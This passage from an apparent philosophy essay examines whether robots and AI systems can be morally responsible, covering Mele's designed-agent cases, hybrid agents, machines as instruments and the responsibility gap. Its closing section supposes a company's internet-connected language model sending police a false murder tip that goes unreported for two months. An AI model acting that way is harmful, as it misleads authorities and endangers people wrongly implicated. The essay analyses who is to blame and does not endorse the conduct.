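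Mele's best-known design case is more extreme. Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary because she wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She has worked out that the zygote will become Ernie, a man with ideal self-control who will think the matter over, decide that he ought to bring the event about, and do so. Mele writes of compatibilists, in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, that "Ernie should strike them as free and morally responsible". He says that in a deterministic universe, no difference between Ernie's origin and any other child's matters to responsibility.

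This is uncomfortable for Hakli and Mäkelä, who took their theory of autonomy from Mele. Diana knew thirty years in advance what Ernie would do, whereas the engineers of a warehouse robot may not know which aisle it will use next week. If other people's planning were enough to excuse an agent, Ernie would have a better excuse than the robot.

Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the robot's values, unlike Ernie's, are unsheddable. Nothing in Ernie's psychology, as the story describes it, would stop him from giving up a value he came to think was bad, although Diana would have foreseen the change. This difference is real, and Mele's theory supports it. But Ernie had a designer too, so Hakli and Mäkelä would no longer be treating design as the problem. They would be excusing the robot mainly because of how its mind works now, and a functionalist could agree with that. They would also have to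 give up the claim that responsible robots are impossible, because a robot that could revise its values as Ernie can would be as responsible as he is.

People also have unsheddable desires, such as the desire for sugar and salt that Gudmunsen mentions. But a craving for salt does not excuse a burglary, and Hakli and Mäkelä can repeat that a robot's basic goal is different because it guides everything the robot does.

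### Gudmunsen's own positions

In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen tries to supply the soft-line reply that he thinks Hakli and Mäkelä lack. He adapts an idea from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define an action's causal source as the earlier factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. When a woman travels home, the source is normally her own decision, because if she had decided to stay, she would have stayed. But if a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the source is the kidnapper. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is another agent's action.

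This lets him distinguish engineers from parents. Parents decide to have a child, but chance and evolution settle its genes. If engineers had wanted something else from a robot, they would have built one that behaved differently. Gudmunsen concludes that none of the artificial systems of his day were autonomous, including those that learned from data. But he rejects the claim that design always rules out autonomy. A designer could set up an evolutionary process to shape the agent, whose actions would then originate in something other than the designer. He is less hopeful about choosing a robot's desires at random, because he doubts this would produce a coherent agent.

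Hakli and Mäkelä could not simply adopt this account, since on their view random mutation and selection can compel a robot's values just as a programmer can. Mele would resist it too. In one of his variations, Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through an electrical field, and he thinks she loses her autonomy just as she does when brainwashed. Gudmunsen has to say that she keeps it, because no agent was involved. He accepts this, and compares her to someone born in Nazi Germany, whose bad luck does not, in his view, remove responsibility. The comparison is not very convincing, because Beth loses values she spent years working out, while a child born there has no earlier values to lose.

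The test is also hard to apply to a robot that learns. A warehouse robot's route depends on its engineers, but also on where the shelves are and on the robot's own calculations. Gudmunsen puts the engineers first because a different design would have produced different behaviour. But a different calculation would have done so too, just as a different decision would have kept the woman from going home.

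Gudmunsen's 2025 article, *Designing responsible agents*, does not depend on this test. In it he reviews philosophers' replies to design cases and argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The replies differ in how severely they constrain the designer. Presumably a hard-line reply requires only that the robot have the right capacities, while the condition in his thesis would also require the designers to keep their own choices from being the source of what the robot does. To defend the impossibility claim, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to reject all of these theories or show that no engineer could meet the constraints.

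## Who answers for what an autonomous system does

Hakli has written much more about why robots are not responsible than about which people are. Hakli and Mäkelä begin their 2016 paper by separating the responsibility of robots from responsible robotics, which concerns what people should build robots to do and allow them to do. They describe responsible robotics as a "collective responsibility of humans". If robots put people out of work, for example, humans, not the robots, are responsible. They also advise thinking hard about whether to create machines that might turn out to be "monsters like us". Hakli's 2019 talk *Can AI be responsible?* makes a similar distinction between AI research and AI agents.

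These remarks do not settle who answers for a particular accident, because "responsible" has two senses here. Research is responsible if the researchers take proper care, while a person is responsible for a harm if others can fairly hold it against her. A laboratory could take every reasonable precaution and still release a robot that injures someone.

Aku Visala, in *Voiko robotti olla moraalisesti vastuullinen toimija?* (Can a robot be a morally responsible agent?), draws a more definite conclusion from Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. He writes that if someone else made the robot for a purpose, the only person it is fitting to blame is the one who designed and made it. But excusing the robot does not make the engineer guilty. Mele's examples make Visala's conclusion appealing because the dean seems to be the one to blame when the brainwashed Beth neglects her friends for her work. However,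 the dean intended to change Beth and knew what he wanted her to become, whereas an engineer may have been careful and had no idea that the robot would hurt anyone.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä also worry about the tendency to apply notions such as autonomy, moral agency and moral responsibility to robots. One reason they give is that these notions are constitutive, meaning that they help make some things what they are. To take an example that is not theirs, a criminal trial differs from a procedure for disposing of dangerous objects because the court treats the defendant as someone who can be responsible. Visala mentions a more practical danger. If people accepted that a system was responsible for what it did, its manufacturers, programmers and users might escape responsibility.

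### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Some philosophers give the machine only a share of the responsibility. F. Allan Hanson holds that responsibility belongs to the whole combination of people and artefacts that produces an outcome. Christian Neuhäuser, who doubts that robots can be responsible by themselves, suggests that people and machines working together can form a hybrid agent, a group treated as one agent.

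Suppose a pharmacist, two nurses and a dosing program manage the medication on a hospital ward, and a patient receives far too much morphine. On the hybrid-agent proposal, the four might together meet the conditions of moral agency, even though the program alone does not. The program would then carry some responsibility for its role in the overdose, as a fairly independent part of the group.

Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. This is plausible, since a small share of responsibility is still responsibility. A nurse with a small share of the blame may owe a patient's family an apology, but a program that could not owe an apology by itself does not become able to owe one by working with nurses. The ward as a whole might still be responsible, since groups sometimes have properties that their members lack, but it would not follow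 that the program had a share. In the same way, a company can be responsible for a death without any of its delivery vans being responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that the hybrid group as a whole can be responsible. Mäkelä's earlier argument about committees is not quite enough to show this. He excused the committee partly because it acts only through its members, each of whom controls her own part. On the ward, one part of the work is under nobody's continuous control, so the case against hybrid agents also needs the argument about robots.

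*Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), a reply to Hanson, contains the simpler objection that an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being responsible for it, even if one judges actions entirely by their consequences. The patient would not have received the overdose without the drip stand, but nobody would hold the drip stand partly responsible.

It is also hard to see what the family would gain. If responsibility is a fixed amount that the group divides, nobody can apologise or face punishment for the program's portion, so there is still a responsibility gap within the group. But responsibility may not be a fixed amount, since two people who push a car over a cliff can each be fully to blame. In that case, the program's share would leave the humans' responsibility undiminished and still not help the family.

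### Machines as instruments

In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) denies that people normally act together with the machines they use. He is answering Sven Nyholm, who compares a person supervising a self-driving car to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and is responsible for it.

Köhler agrees that the human is responsible in the car case, but disagrees that the human and the car are collaborating. He relies on Michael Bratman's account of shared action, on which two agents do something together only if each intends that they do it, their plans fit together and both know this. A passenger intends to use the car to get home. The car, on the view of agency that Köhler adopts, intends to reach an address. The car can do its job without either of them intending that they drive there together.

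Köhler therefore treats such machines as instruments, though he accepts that they are simple agents. People already use simple agents as instruments when they ride horses or search luggage with dogs, and they have norms for doing so. Someone who breeds and trains police dogs has to train them well enough for the work, make sure handlers can control them, warn buyers of the risks and check that these measures have worked. If the breeder neglects these duties and a dog mauls a bystander, the breeder is responsible. Köhler thinks similar norms apply to the designers of AI systems, and that these norms are stricter because a designer has more control over a program than a breeder has over a dog.

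This is a partial answer to Matthias, in whose example an elevator manufacturer could not foresee that one executive would wait half an hour. On Köhler's account, someone who uses an unpredictable machine to pursue a goal, and so exposes an innocent person to a severe risk, is responsible if the harm occurs. She must know about the risk but need not foresee the particular accident.

The answer is only partial because harm can occur even when everyone has met the norms. A well-bred, well-trained dog with a competent handler may still bite a child without anyone having been negligent. People tolerate this with dogs, within limits, but Sparrow would not tolerate it with weapons. He could say that an army should not use an instrument that kills people without anyone being at fault.

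Köhler assumes without argument that current AI systems are not moral agents, and leaves open whether future ones might be. Hakli and Mäkelä could supply that argument, but the two positions are compatible only for fairly simple machines. Norms for police dogs are a poor guide to the conscious, reflective robot in Hakli and Mäkelä's thought experiment, and it is doubtful that anyone would be entitled to use such a robot as an instrument.

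### Devices that do part of a person's thinking

Hakli and Mäkelä returned to combinations of people and machines in a paper with two colleagues at Helsinki. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI-extenders can change their users' responsibility. These devices carry out part of their user's own thinking and are not autonomous themselves. In one example, a taxi driver finds her way around a city expertly with a navigation app and hardly at all without it. The driver and her app are not a hybrid agent, because the app is not a second agent working with her.

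Telakivi and colleagues adapt three conditions of moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it

1. can make free choices,
2. can deliberate about what it ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and
3. is motivated and able to act on that deliberation.

They then imagine Riku, who has trouble reading other people's emotions, as some autistic people do. He often upsets someone without noticing, so he cannot consider what he ought to do about it, although he would like to. A helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and tones of voice would give him the information he lacks. Once he is used to wearing it and takes account of what it detects, he meets the second condition in situations where he previously did not, so others can hold him responsible for how he behaves in them.

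Reko, by contrast, begins as a responsible adult with a crowded schedule. He installs an assistant that plans his day, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. After a while he feels he is no longer in charge, because his daily choices come from the assistant. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he no longer meets the first condition, the ability to choose freely, and that this undermines his status as a moral agent.

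That conclusion may be too quick. Many people let a secretary or a spouse manage their diary, and they are still to blame if they miss a friend's funeral. Telakivi and colleagues say that Reko would probably recover his capacities if he stopped using the assistant. If he can stop, his dependence on it is not unsheddable in Mele's sense. They add, though, that such devices can be addictive and that skills decay with disuse, so stopping may be harder for Reko than it looks.

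Telakivi and colleagues hold that when something goes wrong with an extender, responsibility may lie with the designer in some circumstances and the user in others. Judging someone like Reko depends on whether he chose the device and knew its risks. They point out that the choice becomes less free as daily life relies more on such technology, as has already happened with smartphones. Designers have to consider where people will use a device as well as what it does. A face-recognition app may help someone who cannot recognise faces, but it could be very dangerous in an authoritarian state.

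The three conditions concern what an agent can do now, without specifying how it acquired its abilities. If a robot has all the capacities that Hakli and Mäkelä grant it, it seems to meet the second and third. To exclude it, they would presumably have to say that it fails the first because a choice based on compelled pro-attitudes is not free.

### Whether the gap remains

Hakli and Mäkelä rule out holding the machine responsible, but this does not show that any human had the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. Their argument therefore leaves the responsibility gap open. It also rules out closing the gap by building robots advanced enough to take the blame themselves.

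Hakli and Mäkelä's remark about the collective responsibility of humans does not supply what is missing. If robots caused mass unemployment, it would result from many deliberate decisions by employers who could see what they were doing. A single unexpected decision by a learning machine is different. They themselves suggest in 2019 that no collection of people has the necessary knowledge of such decisions or control over them.

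Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues against both pessimists who want to halt AI systems because of the gap and optimists who hope to bridge it. He thinks the ways people hold one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to include machines. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) concedes that machines are too unlike humans to bear the same sorts of responsibility. But he locates responsibility mainly in the relationships and practices of a moral community, and such communities now include artificial agents.

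Tigard cites a 2016 report in which a mother said that a security robot at a Stanford shopping centre had injured her 16-month-old son. Shoppers could be angry with the robot and its owners could take it off patrol, which would perhaps be a way of holding it responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä could allow this and still say that the robot did not deserve the anger. The mother would presumably also want to know why anyone had let it patrol among small children.

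Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior officer could fill the responsibility gap by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does, even without any other causal link to its actions. Someone would then answer for the deaths in Sparrow's example, and the officer would at least have volunteered. But accepting blame does not give the officer more control over the robot, and the philosopher Bruce Waller argues that blaming people for things they cannot control often makes them helpless and apathetic.

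Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, uses Waller's work to question whether the gap is worth worrying about. Gogoshin argued in 2021 that well-behaved robots could be responsible, but here assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame and that responsibility gaps do arise. In Gogoshin's view, though, blame often does harm, and people can get most of what they want from it in other ways. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine without caring any more about the people he might hit. People convicted of crimes are often too poor or disadvantaged to make the amends others demand, and then face further blame for failing.

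Waller's main example is the car maker Toyota. In its early years, as he tells it, managers punished individual workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small problems until they became big ones, and cars left the factory with several defects. Toyota later treated finding a problem as a contribution and looked for its causes in the whole process, and the company became known for its quality. Waller reports that errors also fell dramatically in air traffic control after a similar change.

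These examples show that an organisation can prevent harm better by not looking for culprits. They are less helpful about harm already done to someone outside the organisation. Toyota's managers wanted better cars, but the relatives of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers would want more than an assurance that the next aircraft will be better. Gogoshin accepts that people who do grave and malicious harm should not get away with it, and thinks that justice is possible without retribution. Even so, a system without blame needs people whose job is to find and correct errors, and others can ask whether those people did their job.

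### A false tip to the police

Suppose a company tests its own language model with live internet access, and the model sends the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody intended this, and the company takes two months to notice and tell the police.

Hakli does not apply his view to this case, but it implies that the model is not responsible for the false tip, because the company engineered the character from which it acted. That leaves the people at the company. In Matthias's elevator example, the manufacturer and the operator could each blame the other, but here one company both made and deployed the model. The company can also decide whether its models have access to the live internet, which was an important condition of the incident.

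It is less clear what anyone at the company knew. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the model would send the police a false tip about a murder. By Köhler's standard, however, people there could still be responsible if they should have expected a model with internet access to do something harmful on a real website and did not take reasonable precautions.

The delay is easier to judge, because it is the job of the company's staff to check what a model has done and tell the people affected. They could be at fault for taking two months even if nobody was at fault for the tip itself. Gogoshin's doubts about blame would not make the delay less serious. A company has to notice an error before it can learn from it, and Toyota's method worked because workers reported problems while they were still small.
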